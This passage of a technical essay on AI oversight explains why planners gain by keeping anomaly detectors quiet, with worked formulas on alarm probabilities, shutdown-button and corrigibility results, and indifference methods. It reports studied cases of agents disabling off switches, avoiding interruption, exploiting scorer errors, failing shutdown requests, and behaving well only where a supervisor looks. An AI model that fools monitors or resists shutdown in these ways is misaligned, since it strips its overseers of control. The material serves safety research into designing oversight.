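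Bakshi and Bose tested this on 2,042 states, using the true size of the error. The rule never did worse than a random pick. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but in its worst states it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations of true return. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to reach one of these states.

In practice σ is unknown, so they estimated it from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the scorer ranks a share *c* of these pairs correctly, its correlation with the truth is roughly sin(π(*c* − ½)). The correlation is 0.71 when 75% of the pairs are ranked correctly and 0 at 50%, where the rule switches the search off. With an error-free ranking of the 100 pairs, the rule succeeded in all 50 runs on the plate and all 50 with each kind of drawer label.

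The rule was safe mostly because it limited the search. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, its average return was 840, compared with 852 for averaging all the plans equally and 898 for the copied policy alone. With human labels, it always switched the search off. On the window task, where search helps, limiting it reduced the return. The rule beat the copied policy only on the hopper task.

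The result also depended on who ranked the 100 pairs. The drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs when the person who had labelled the scorer's training data ranked them, and in all 10 when the other researcher did. Correcting for the many pairs that the first person had called ties also brought the result back to 10 of 10. If the scorer and the person checking it share a mistake, the check will make the scorer look more reliable than it is.

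### From rewards to anomalies

The 76% drop does not indicate how often dangerous plans would get past a detector. The scorer in these experiments measures reward rather than anomaly. The planner tried to push the scorer's rating as high as possible, whereas a planner limited by a detector only has to stay below the threshold. The task failure, a closed drawer, was also harmless.

The problem with held-out tests carries over more directly, and so does a partial remedy. Engineers can test a detector on the planner's own proposals before the planner controls anything real. In a further test, Bakshi and Bose kept the drawer labels at 500 but took half of them from the planner's own runs. The average return under hard search rose from 504 to 834, but the drawer still stayed shut in 2 of 10 runs.

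The bound also applies to a detector if the error is defined as the harm that the combined score leaves out. In the earlier worked example, about one unflagged plan in 95,000 is dangerous. If each dangerous plan does harm *H* and the score is otherwise correct, σ is only about 0.3% of *H*. But a planner that takes the top plan out of 95,000 has an *s* of about 308, so σ*s* is roughly equal to *H*. The bound therefore allows for the full harm at about the search size that would include one missed dangerous plan on average.

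One remedy in the robot experiments included a rough anomaly check. Five scorers were trained, and a plan's score was reduced when they disagreed, since disagreement often means the plan is unlike the training data. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, this raised the return under hard search from 504 to 801, and the drawer opened every time. With human labels, it opened in only one of 10 runs. The five scorers had learned from the same labels and shared many mistakes, so their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

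### A halt state for unfamiliar territory

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, had earlier built a planning method around such disagreement, for cases where a robot must learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't experiment. The method first learns a model of how the world responds to actions. A planner that relies on this model everywhere will favour actions whose results the model overestimates.

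MOReL therefore measures anomaly by the disagreement between several networks, as Zhang's power-grid monitor does. If any two of its four networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold, the method treats that combination of state and action as unknown. In the planner's model, every unknown combination leads to HALT, an inescapable state with a large negative reward. The planner then looks for the best policy in this modified model.

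HALT resembles a fallback but exists only during planning, so nothing stops the robot if it enters unfamiliar territory while running. HALT works much like a limit inside the search, except that the planner can still choose a plan with some risk of HALT if the rest of the plan has a high enough reward.

In the theory behind the method, a policy's value in the altered world can exceed its real value by at most 2γ*R*α/(1 − γ)², leaving aside errors about the starting state. Here *R* is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the factor by which the planner discounts each later step, and α is the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities within the known region. The bound holds for every policy the search might find, as long as the detector admits only combinations where the error is below α.

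With γ = 0.99, the bound is 19,800*R*α, but the total returns of two policies can never differ by more than 200*R*. The bound is therefore informative only if the model's probabilities are accurate to within about one percentage point throughout the known region. The practical version of MOReL can't verify this accuracy, because it uses disagreement between networks as a substitute for the true error.

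The method still worked well. Kidambi and colleagues tested it on four simulated bodies with five sets of recordings each, and it had the best result in 12 of the 20 combinations, compared with 5 for the next best method. Without the detector, the planner did respectably at first, but on three of the four bodies its real performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement. With the detector, performance rose steadily and the predicted return never went far above the real one.

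The detector also made the planner's results depend on the quality of its recordings. On a four-legged body, MOReL reached a return of 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with the same amount of data from random movements.

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) later tested whether the disagreement measure detects the errors that matter. On recordings from other policies, its rank correlation with the model's true error was 0.79 for the cheetah and 0.77 for the hopper. They then trained policies inside the model with no penalty, picked the five whose predicted returns were most inflated, and tested the measure on those policies' behaviour. The correlation fell to 0.58 for the cheetah but only to 0.75 for the hopper.

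A search that exploited the model sometimes made the detector less informative, even though the resulting policies had no reason to keep the networks' disagreement low. The test doesn't cover a planner that is penalised for disagreement and looks for errors on which all the networks agree. Lu and colleagues also found that successful uncertainty measures can give low uncertainty for data far from the recordings. These measures track the model's error more closely than how unfamiliar the data is, which suits MOReL's purpose but would be a weakness in a detector meant to flag anything strange.

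Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, question the usual explanation for why such penalties help. When they replaced the learned model with the true physics, learning failed on most tasks, although a more accurate model should have improved it. To limit accumulated errors, these methods simulate only a few steps at a time, so some states appear only at the end of a simulation. The learner never tries an action from those states, so it never corrects its estimates of their value. Those estimates can become extremely high and steer the learner towards the states. With a perfect model, uncertainty is zero, so the penalty that had kept the learner away disappears.

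Sims and colleagues ran this test on MOPO, a close relative of MOReL. They extend the conclusion to every method whose penalty is zero when the model is perfect, but the conclusion is less certain for MOReL, which trains its policies with a different algorithm. If they are right, a detector can improve results for reasons unrelated to the danger its designers had in mind, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that it catches that danger.

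Researchers still use MOReL's basic idea. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts simulations short when MOReL's disagreement measure gets too high, and without this step its planner performed worse than the policy it was meant to improve. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a halt state but uses a different detector and gives the state a reward of zero. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) argues that a limit on uncertainty keeps the model's errors small if the model is flexible enough to represent the environment. If it isn't, several networks may agree on the same wrong prediction.

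There is also a theoretical reason not to expect a complete cure. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the second is better in the real world. It proves that on large sets of policies, essentially every model that ranks policies differently from reality is exploitable. The proof shows that such a pair of policies exists, but not that the difference is large or that a particular planner will find it. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which any reversal stays below a chosen size.

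### Staying close to an imitator

A detector can also measure anomaly with an imitator, a model that predicts what a trusted person would do, and treat a plan as anomalous if the imitator gives it a low probability. Similarly, developers who train language models with rewards penalise the new model for its KL divergence from an earlier one that only predicts text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that such a limit may permit behaviour the trusted person would never show.

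If the imitator gives an action a probability of 1 in 22,000, a planner that always takes this action uses up about 10 nats of the limit. An action with a probability of zero would use up an infinite amount, so a limit based on the trusted person's real probabilities would exclude anything the person would never do. But a learned imitator is uncertain in new situations, so it has to give some probability to actions the person would in fact refuse, and the planner can exploit that.

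Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's past actions and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Every explanation has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues a high score. No record from before the event can distinguish the two. The twin's program is longer because it must also describe the event, the score and a way of searching for good plans, but these descriptions can be short.

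Suppose, for illustration, that they add 20 bits. The twins then have at least about a millionth of the total weight. Once the event happens, the planner can act as the twins predict for a one-off penalty of about 14 nats, however long it continues. The theorem holds for any trusted person, however careful. A longer record of that person's behaviour helps very little. As the record grows, some simple events happen for the first time, but the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

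Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student in a conversation, and the planner, which started from the same model, played the teacher. The planner got a higher reward when an automatic rater scored the student's replies as more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and gave the planner half the maximum reward. Over a whole conversation, the planner could depart from Mixtral's usual behaviour by at most 10 nats or 20 nats, depending on the limit set.

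With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. It used most of the budget on the first few silent turns. After those turns, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent only part of the time. When another language model compared the transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat version 89% of the time and over the 10-nat version 85% of the time.

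A 10-nat budget allows behaviour to which the imitator assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student's remarks. If they are right, the planner stayed close to the imitator while moving much further from the people whose writing the imitator learned from. With the same 20-nat budget, silent turns made up a larger share of longer conversations, so behaviour can change completely even when the average departure per word is small.

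The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning a high reward, so the test doesn't confirm the claim that near-optimal plans tend to have short descriptions. The planner never waited for an unprecedented event, and its behaviour was rude but not dangerous. The researchers did only seven training runs and discarded one because the planner had learned too little. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

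## When the planner gains by keeping the detector quiet

The planner in Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments would not have scored higher by influencing a check on its plans. But if an alarm would stop a planner from using a good plan, anything that makes the alarm less likely raises its expected score, so its calculations favour keeping the detector quiet.

Selection and motive can occur separately. A wide search can find dangerous plans that look normal even when alarms don't affect the score, and a planner that compares only two plans can have a strong motive to avoid an alarm. If selection is the only problem, the detector stays as its designers built it, and they can measure its errors on the planner's own proposals. But a planner with a motive to avoid alarms may alter the detector, or behave differently when it predicts a test, and then earlier measurements no longer apply.

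### What a quieter detector is worth

Let *U* be the score the planner expects if its plan goes ahead, *F* the score it expects from the fallback, and *p* the probability of an alarm (earlier, *p* stood for a plan). The planner's expected score is

(1 − *p*)*U* + *pF*

If the planner lowers *p* by *d*, its expected score becomes (1 − *p* + *d*)*U* + (*p* − *d*)*F*, which is higher by *d*(*U* − *F*).

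Suppose a completed delivery is worth 100 to the drone's planner, landing early after an alarm is worth 0, and the chance of an alarm is 0.3. The expected score is 70. If the planner can reduce the chance of an alarm to 0.1, the expected score rises to 90. Even a worse route can score higher if it is less likely to trigger an alarm. A route worth only 78 when completed, with a 0.1 chance of an alarm, has an expected score of 70.2, slightly above the original 70.

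Whether the planner has a motive to keep the detector quiet depends only on how the planner itself values the outcomes. If its score covers only flight time and battery use, it gains the same 20 points whether its route is dangerous or harmless. Even a planner that proposes only harmless plans has a motive, because false alarms lower its score. With a 5% false alarm rate, it would gain 5 points from a permanently silent detector.

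The gain is also the same however the planner lowers *p*. The planner can choose a more ordinary route, as the designers hope and the HALT penalty in MOReL encourages. It can also choose a route that the detector misjudges, or interfere with the detector, and it will favour whichever method gives up the least reward.

The sign of *U* − *F* determines the direction of the motive. With *U* = 100, the expected scores are:

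| Value of the fallback | Expected score at *p* = 0.3 | Expected score at *p* = 0.1 | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 90 | Avoid alarms |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 120 | 106 | 102 | Cause alarms |

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved corresponding results for a machine with a shutdown button. In their model, the machine acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the machine acts again. It pursues its ordinary goal if they don't press the button and receives a fixed value for shutting down if they do. If that value is too low, the machine prefers an action that makes a press less likely, even if that action serves its ordinary goal somewhat less well. If the value is too high, it prefers an action that makes a press more likely. They warn that a machine that can't press its own button might then do harm to get the programmers to press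 it. According to *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, these results follow directly from maximizing expected utility and don't depend on anything specific to shutdown.

Because interference also lowers the value of the delivery, the fallback can be worth somewhat less than the delivery without giving the planner a reason to interfere. If interference takes 5 points off that value, cutting the chance of an alarm from 0.3 to 0.1 benefits the planner only when the fallback is worth less than 77.5. Designers could also set *F* equal to *U* or higher, but both designs create other problems.

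### What has to be in place

A gain in the formula need not change what a planner does. In *The Veto Variable*, a single-author preprint about human power to override AI systems, Clark (2026) argues that a lower chance of a veto may always be valuable to a system with a settled goal, but that this becomes an incentive only if some available action lowers the chance and is worth taking. Otherwise, the system has only what Clark calls a regret.

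The planner first needs some model of the detector. A program that scores every route as if the drone will certainly fly it doesn't include *p* in its calculation, so it can't favour routes with a lower *p*. Soares and colleagues note that simple programs are easy to shut down for this reason, and that problems arise when a system is autonomous and general enough to consider interfering. The model doesn't have to be explicit, since a system that learns from rewards can pick up the habit of avoiding alarms because alarms preceded low rewards.

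The planner also needs an action that influences the alarm. *Human Control* (2023) includes this condition in its definition of a shutdown problem, which requires a causal path from the system's first decision to a human instruction, then to a second decision, to whether the system shuts down, and finally to a utility. Cutting the link between the first decision and the instruction would remove the system's influence over the instruction, but with an anomaly detector, designers can cut only part of that link. They can keep the planner away from the detector's hardware and records, but the detector still has to examine a plan that the planner chose.

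Finally, the planner's horizon must be long enough for the later gain to outweigh the immediate loss. Suppose the planner gives up 5 points now for an expected gain of 20 that arrives *n* steps later, and it multiplies future scores by γ for each step of delay. Interference is worthwhile if 20γ^*n* is greater than 5. At γ = 0.99, this holds for delays of up to 137 steps, and at γ = 0.9, for delays of up to 13. A short horizon weakens the motive to interfere, but it also weakens the planner, as it did with Bakshi and Bose's hopper.

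Some formal results about shutdown depend on the same condition. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who argue that a trained system is likely to avoid shutdown in situations unlike its training. Their result requires the system to discount the future only slightly. They also assume that if several reward functions fit the training equally well, each is equally likely to result. Thorstad finds this second assumption implausible, because current systems carry over much of what they learn to new situations.

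### If the alarm is informative

The formula assumes that *U* is the same whether or not the alarm sounds. Thorstad objects to a similar assumption in work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley's theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If the agent would rather keep running, and its preferences and reasoning meet six conditions, it reliably tries to prevent the press. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be bad. An agent that cares about the outcome should therefore revise its view of its own plan, and may then prefer to stop.

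This can reverse the motive. The worked example had a miss rate of 1%, a false alarm rate of 5% and one dangerous plan in 1,000. Suppose the planner values a harmless plan at 100, a dangerous one at −10,000 and the fallback at 0. Drawing a plan at random then has an expected value of 89.9 without the detector and 94.8 with it, so silencing the detector would lower the expected value by 4.9. The planner is better off with the fallback whenever the alarm sounds because about 2% of the flagged plans are dangerous, which brings their average value down to −96.

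Whether the planner gains by silencing the detector therefore depends on the plan's value in the cases where the alarm would have sounded. This argument works only if the planner's score includes the harm and the planner relies on the detector's evidence. If the score leaves out the harm, every plan is worth 100 to the planner, and it gains 5.1 points by silencing the detector. The designers installed the detector because they feared this kind of omission.

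Thorstad considers complete indifference to harm a strong assumption that needs its own defence. He argues that a system that doesn't always do what people want is still far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Clark accepts that a system unsure of its goal may prefer to let people keep their veto, if its uncertainty is well calibrated and the people decide rationally. But a system gains nothing from the alarm's evidence if it treats its goal as settled and doesn't expect an override to correct that goal or its own mistakes. Whether advanced systems will be like this is an open empirical question.

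### When the machine's actions are overridden

Whether a planner that learns from experience comes to take the detector into account depends on how it learns. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

The standard model of such learning is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ. The program's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Langlois and Everitt add a function *P_A*(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that action *a* actually takes place in state *s* when the policy is π. With an anomaly detector, the policy's action takes place if there is no alarm,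 and the fallback takes place if there is one. Because *P_A* can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects or simulates a program before letting it act.

A program can avoid overrides by steering towards states where they are less likely, for example by disabling an off switch in advance, or by choosing a current action that won't trigger one. Whether it learns to do either depends on what its learning algorithm maximizes.

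Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, it moves the estimate for the executed action towards

*R* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

where *R* is the reward, *s′* is the next state and the maximum is over all actions *a′*. If the detector replaces flying with landing, Q-learning updates its estimate for landing and leaves the one for flying alone. The maximum also assumes that the program will be free to take the best action next time. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning therefore ends up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode it. It has no incentive to avoid overrides.

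Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces Q-learning's maximum with the estimate for one particular next action. In virtual Sarsa, this is the action the policy proposes, so the algorithm ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. In empirical Sarsa, it is the action that takes place, so the algorithm learns to avoid states where overrides are likely, but it ignores the chance that its current action will be overridden. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that receive the most reward in practice, so they adapt to overrides in every way that raises the reward.

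Earlier researchers had suspected that whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether it is on-policy, meaning it learns about the policy it is following, or off-policy, meaning it can learn about a different one. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

The proofs for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa assume that the program carries out every action in every state infinitely often, and blocked attempts don't count. A perfect detector would break this assumption by always blocking dangerous actions, so the guarantee wouldn't apply and the program would never learn what those actions are worth.

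### An experiment with a supervisor

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in a small artificial environment where the program chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In either task, it can do the work as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward. Working as intended earns 0 in the simulated task and 2 in the real one, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulated task and 3 in the real one. Before the program acts in the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the program gets a reward of −3. One time in ten, the program is put in the task it didn't choose.

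| Algorithm | Task chosen | In the simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Behaviour the supervisor wants | Real | Works honestly | Works honestly | 1.8 |

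The averages follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten rule. Every one of 100 training runs per algorithm ended with the behaviour shown.

Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor looks. Selecting for the highest reward was enough to produce this behavior, without programmed deception or an explicit model of the supervisor, though it took far more training than the other algorithms needed. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt call them arguably the best choices because the supervisor can see them trying to exploit the flaw in the reward and can fix it.

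So a planner may end up taking the detector into account if training rewards it for what finally happens, even when the designer meant the detector only to veto actions the planner had already chosen. Developers could produce the same effect by training 20 planners with Q-learning and releasing the one with the highest reward after overrides, which is a small evolutionary search.

The theory covers programs that store a separate value for each state and action, but leaves out some important methods. The tests used tiny environments. In a one-step test, Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly, and found that it behaved unlike any of the other four algorithms. They left the explanation to later work.

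### The off-switch task

The best-known test of this kind is in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid-based environments from DeepMind. A simulated robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. On the direct route, it has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A detour takes it past a button that turns interruptions off.

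*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reused the task, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if the robot isn't interrupted, while the detour takes 12 steps and earns 38. An interrupted robot finishes with −100. In the formula, *U* is 42, *F* is −100 and *d* is 0.5, so disabling the interruption adds 71 points to the expected score and the detour subtracts 4, raising it from −29 to 38.

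Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network algorithms on the task. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to disable the interruption. Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, ignored the interruption, but only after a small change made it learn from the action taken instead of the one it had proposed. A program that learns from its proposed actions treats an override as a consequence of the proposal, so it learns to avoid overrides.

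When Langlois and Everitt repeated the task with their four algorithms, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the button alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to press it. The results reversed in a companion task, where a robot can drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its movements then become random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. An algorithm that can't account for overrides also can't account for damage to its own control. Designers can sometimes get the right behavior in both tasks by choosing which changes the algorithm treats as overrides and which as ordinary consequences, but they must know in advance which changes belong in each group.

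Researchers have since given the off-switch task to language-model agents, as in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic settings, sending shutdown requests to seven language models during computer tasks. Every model sometimes failed to comply, at overall rates of 0.8% to 3.6% across three settings. These results don't establish that a motive like the one in the formula caused the failures.

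### The non-adversarial principle

Yudkowsky proposes to avoid giving the planner a motive to keep the detector quiet. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states his rule as "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system with broad abilities like a person's.) Under this rule, designers of a system with an off switch should first ask how to make the system want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch.

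Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that designers are responsible for every computation they run. Designers who build a planner that looks for ways past its detector are running a search that will harm them if it succeeds, and relying on it to fail. Soares and colleagues consider this a mistake even when the designers are confident that the search will fail. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, when a sensible engineer would redesign the coil.

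Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two ways to follow the principle. Designers can direct the system, so that it pursues the right outcome and its search can safely succeed. Or they can limit it, so that it doesn't reason about areas where its goals may be wrong. Opposing a system means trying to make a harmful search fail, and it should serve as a backup to the other two.

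Arbital calls the implementation a major open problem, because the motive tends to reappear elsewhere when designers remove it in one place. A system whose goals include having a shutdown button may still gain if nobody presses it. If its goals favor a press whenever people want one, it gains by making people not want one. If it doesn't resist shutdown, it may first build another system to finish its task. Designers could try to keep the system from considering the button at all, but a system that looks for the best explanation of its surroundings will tend to discover it.

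An imperfect safeguard can still catch some dangerous plans. Suppose the main design has a 2% chance of failing in a way that leads to a dangerous plan, and the detector would catch 30% of such plans from a planner trying to avoid alarms. The detector would then reduce the risk from 2% to 1.4%. Arbital accepts this point and compares such measures to the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build in case the core melts, though they design the plant so that it won't.

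The benefit disappears if having a detector makes the designers less careful. With a main design that fails 3% of the time, the same detector leaves a risk of 2.1%, slightly higher than that of the better design without a detector. A detector can also create a new conflict. The robot in the off-switch task had no reason to take the detour until somebody could interrupt it, and a more capable planner might do more damage by interfering with its overseers than by carrying out its original plan.

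*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside an AI agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. This removes some of the ways the planner could influence an alarm. But the planner still chooses the plan that the detector examines, and the difference between *U* and *F* stays the same.

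## Making the planner indifferent to the alarm

A planner gains by keeping the detector quiet only if a completed plan is worth more to it than the fallback. Designers can remove this gain by changing what the planner receives when the alarm sounds.

### Compensating the planner

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a hypothetical AI whose goals nobody fully understands and a guard who can blow it up at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI planning betrayal would first try to take control of the explosives or the guard. But if being blown up were worth exactly as much to the AI as succeeding, taking control would only add steps that might go wrong. The AI would probably attempt its betrayal with the explosives still in place, and the guard could stop it. To make the AI indifferent in this way, designers must be able to read and modify its goal, but they don't have to understand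 it.

The method applies to an event that may or may not happen, such as an alarm. Outcomes without an alarm keep their original utility, *u*. Outcomes with an alarm get a new one:

*v* = *u* − *U*(alarm) + *U*(no alarm)

Here *U*(alarm) is the average utility the AI expects if the alarm sounds, given everything that has happened so far, and *U*(no alarm) is the average it expects otherwise. The correction makes the average of *v* equal in the two cases, so the AI gains nothing by changing the probability of an alarm.

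For the drone, these averages are *F*, the value of the fallback, and *U*, the value of the completed plan. The planner therefore receives a compensation of *U* − *F* whenever the alarm sounds, and its expected score becomes

(1 − *p*)*U* + *p*(*F* + *U* − *F*) = *U*

With *U* = 100 and *F* = 0, the compensation is 100, and the planner's expected score is 100 whether the chance of an alarm is 0.3 or 0.1. The planner no longer chooses a route worth 78 because it sets off fewer alarms. Interference that loses 5 points lowers the expected score to 95.

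A fixed fallback value of 100 would also remove the motive, but only while the plan is worth exactly 100. If the drone found a route worth 130, the fallback would be worth 30 less than the route, whereas the compensation would rise with the route's value. Soares and colleagues make the same point about an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. They use a correction of this kind to join an ordinary goal to a separate goal for shutting down, and they prove that the resulting agent won't accept any loss, however small, to change the chance of a shutdown. It still shuts down when somebody presses the button. In longer tasks, the designers need a separate correction for every partial history of actions and observations.

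The correction must also use the planner's own estimates. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this requirement to every method of this type. If the designers value a completed delivery at 90 and the planner values it at 100, a correction based on the designers' value leaves a gap of 10.

The calculation also breaks down if the AI is certain the alarm will sound, because *U*(no alarm) is then an average over impossible outcomes, and computing it means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong therefore prefers events that nobody can predict, such as a quantum measurement. An anomaly detector that always gives the same verdict on the same plan is a poor fit, because a capable planner may predict the verdict. Designers could avoid the division by using the plan's ordinary score as *U*(no alarm).

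### Planning as if the alarm could not sound

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a related method, effective disbelief, in which an agent plans as if some event could never happen. They compare two gamblers. One is certain that a coin will land tails, so she will bet on tails at any odds. The other knows that the coin may land heads, but if it does, she will receive the same fixed sum whatever she bets. Her bet matters only if the coin lands tails, so she will accept the same odds. In general, an agent that receives a constant reward if an event happens, and its ordinary reward otherwise, behaves as if the event were impossible.

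A constant is easier to set than a compensation, because nobody has to estimate what the plan would have earned. However, the proof requires an event whose probability the agent can't influence, and the planner can influence an anomaly alarm by choosing the plan that the detector examines. If the constant were higher than the value of the plan, the planner would try to set off the alarm.

A random switch between the detector and the fallback would meet the requirement. Suppose the switch connects them 999 times in 1,000, a device makes the draw after the planner has finished, and the planner receives a fixed score whenever the two are connected. The planner's choice then affects its score only in the remaining case, where no alarm can stop the plan, so it plans as if the detector were disconnected. However, one alarm in 1,000 has no effect. The planner also gains nothing by carrying out the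 fallback well, so a separate program should run it. Under Soares and colleagues' correction, by contrast, the agent still has a goal to pursue after the button is pressed.

Designers can also make the agent disbelieve a different event. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Half the customers are adults, and two-thirds of customers look the age they are. A person checks the identity of 1% of customers. The robot earns an average of 0.99 per customer if it gives everybody a wristband, and about 0.50 if it gives them only to customers who look like adults. If its reward is zero for every customer the person doesn't check, it behaves as if all customers will be checked, and gives wristbands and drinks only to those it believes to be adults.

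### Learning under interruption

Instead of changing the reward, designers can use a learning algorithm that treats interruptions as outside its task. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates how interruptions can otherwise change what an agent learns. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

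An algorithm is called safely interruptible if it learns to act as well as it could in a world without interruptions, regardless of what triggers the interruptions or what it has to do during them. This must hold even as the chance that an interruption takes effect approaches 1. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa meet this definition, but empirical Sarsa doesn't.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of this result for an ideal learner that no computer could run. In any deterministic environment that a program can describe, the learner's average shortfall from the best uninterrupted behaviour shrinks to zero over time. Even great learning ability therefore doesn't by itself produce a motive to resist interruption. They leave open whether algorithms that search directly over whole policies could be made safe in this way.

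The learner must keep trying every action, so the proofs require that some interruptions fail to take effect. One schedule that works for Q-learning lets an interruption fail with probability 1/√*n* after *n* visits to a state, which is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. If the detector misses 1% of dangerous plans, a 1% failure rate would roughly double the share of dangerous plans that go ahead.

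Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have specified the reward correctly and that interruptions threaten to distort what the agent learns from it. Designers add an anomaly detector, however, mainly because the reward may be wrong. A safely interruptible agent with a flawed reward will learn to exploit the flaw as effectively as if it had never been interrupted.

### The effect on detection

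In the worked example, one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, and dangerous plans score 3 points higher on average. The best dangerous plan among a million candidates averages 6.2 points, and the best harmless one averages 4.9. An indifferent planner ignores the detector and proposes a dangerous plan 99.9% of the time. If the detector gets one veto and the planner can't retry, the results differ sharply from those of a limit inside the search:

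| Candidates | Design | Dangerous plan carried out | Harmless plan carried out | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Veto | 0.3% | 63% | 36% |
| 1,000 | Limit | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | Veto | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 1,000,000 | Limit | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| 1,000,000,000 | Veto | 1.0% | under 0.01% | 99.0% |
| 1,000,000,000 | Limit | 99% | 1% | 0% |

Under the veto, a dangerous plan goes ahead only if the planner proposes one and the detector misses it, so the probability is the chance of a dangerous proposal multiplied by the detector's 1% miss rate. A wider search pushes the chance of a dangerous proposal towards 1, but the chance that one goes ahead can't rise above 1% under the veto, as it can under the limit.

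With a thousand candidates, the two designs are about equally safe, but the limit is much more useful. The veto becomes far safer only when the search is so wide that the system hardly ever completes its task. With a million candidates, 1,000 decisions under the veto would produce about 10 dangerous flights and one harmless flight.

Designers who knew all these figures wouldn't choose the veto. Suppose landing is worth nothing and a dangerous flight does *H* times as much harm as a harmless flight does good. With a million candidates, the limit gives the best average result if *H* is below about 2.5. Above that, leaving the drone on the ground is best.

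Designers don't know how often their planner will propose something dangerous, and the veto helps them find out. A planner that proposes only harmless plans raises an alarm 5% of the time, so it would raise three in a row in about one of every 8,000 sets of three decisions. The indifferent planner with a million candidates raises three in a row 97% of the time. Operators who withdraw a planner after three consecutive alarms would usually withdraw this one after its first three decisions, with about a 3% chance that a dangerous flight had already taken place. Under the limit, the same three decisions would include a dangerous flight 64% of the time, and no alarm would sound.

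### When the cap holds

The 1% cap depends on the detector's miss rate for the plans an indifferent planner proposes, which are the highest-scoring dangerous ones. The worked example assumes the detector misses these as often as other dangerous plans. If it misses 20% of them, the cap is 20%, even if it misses only 1% of dangerous plans overall.

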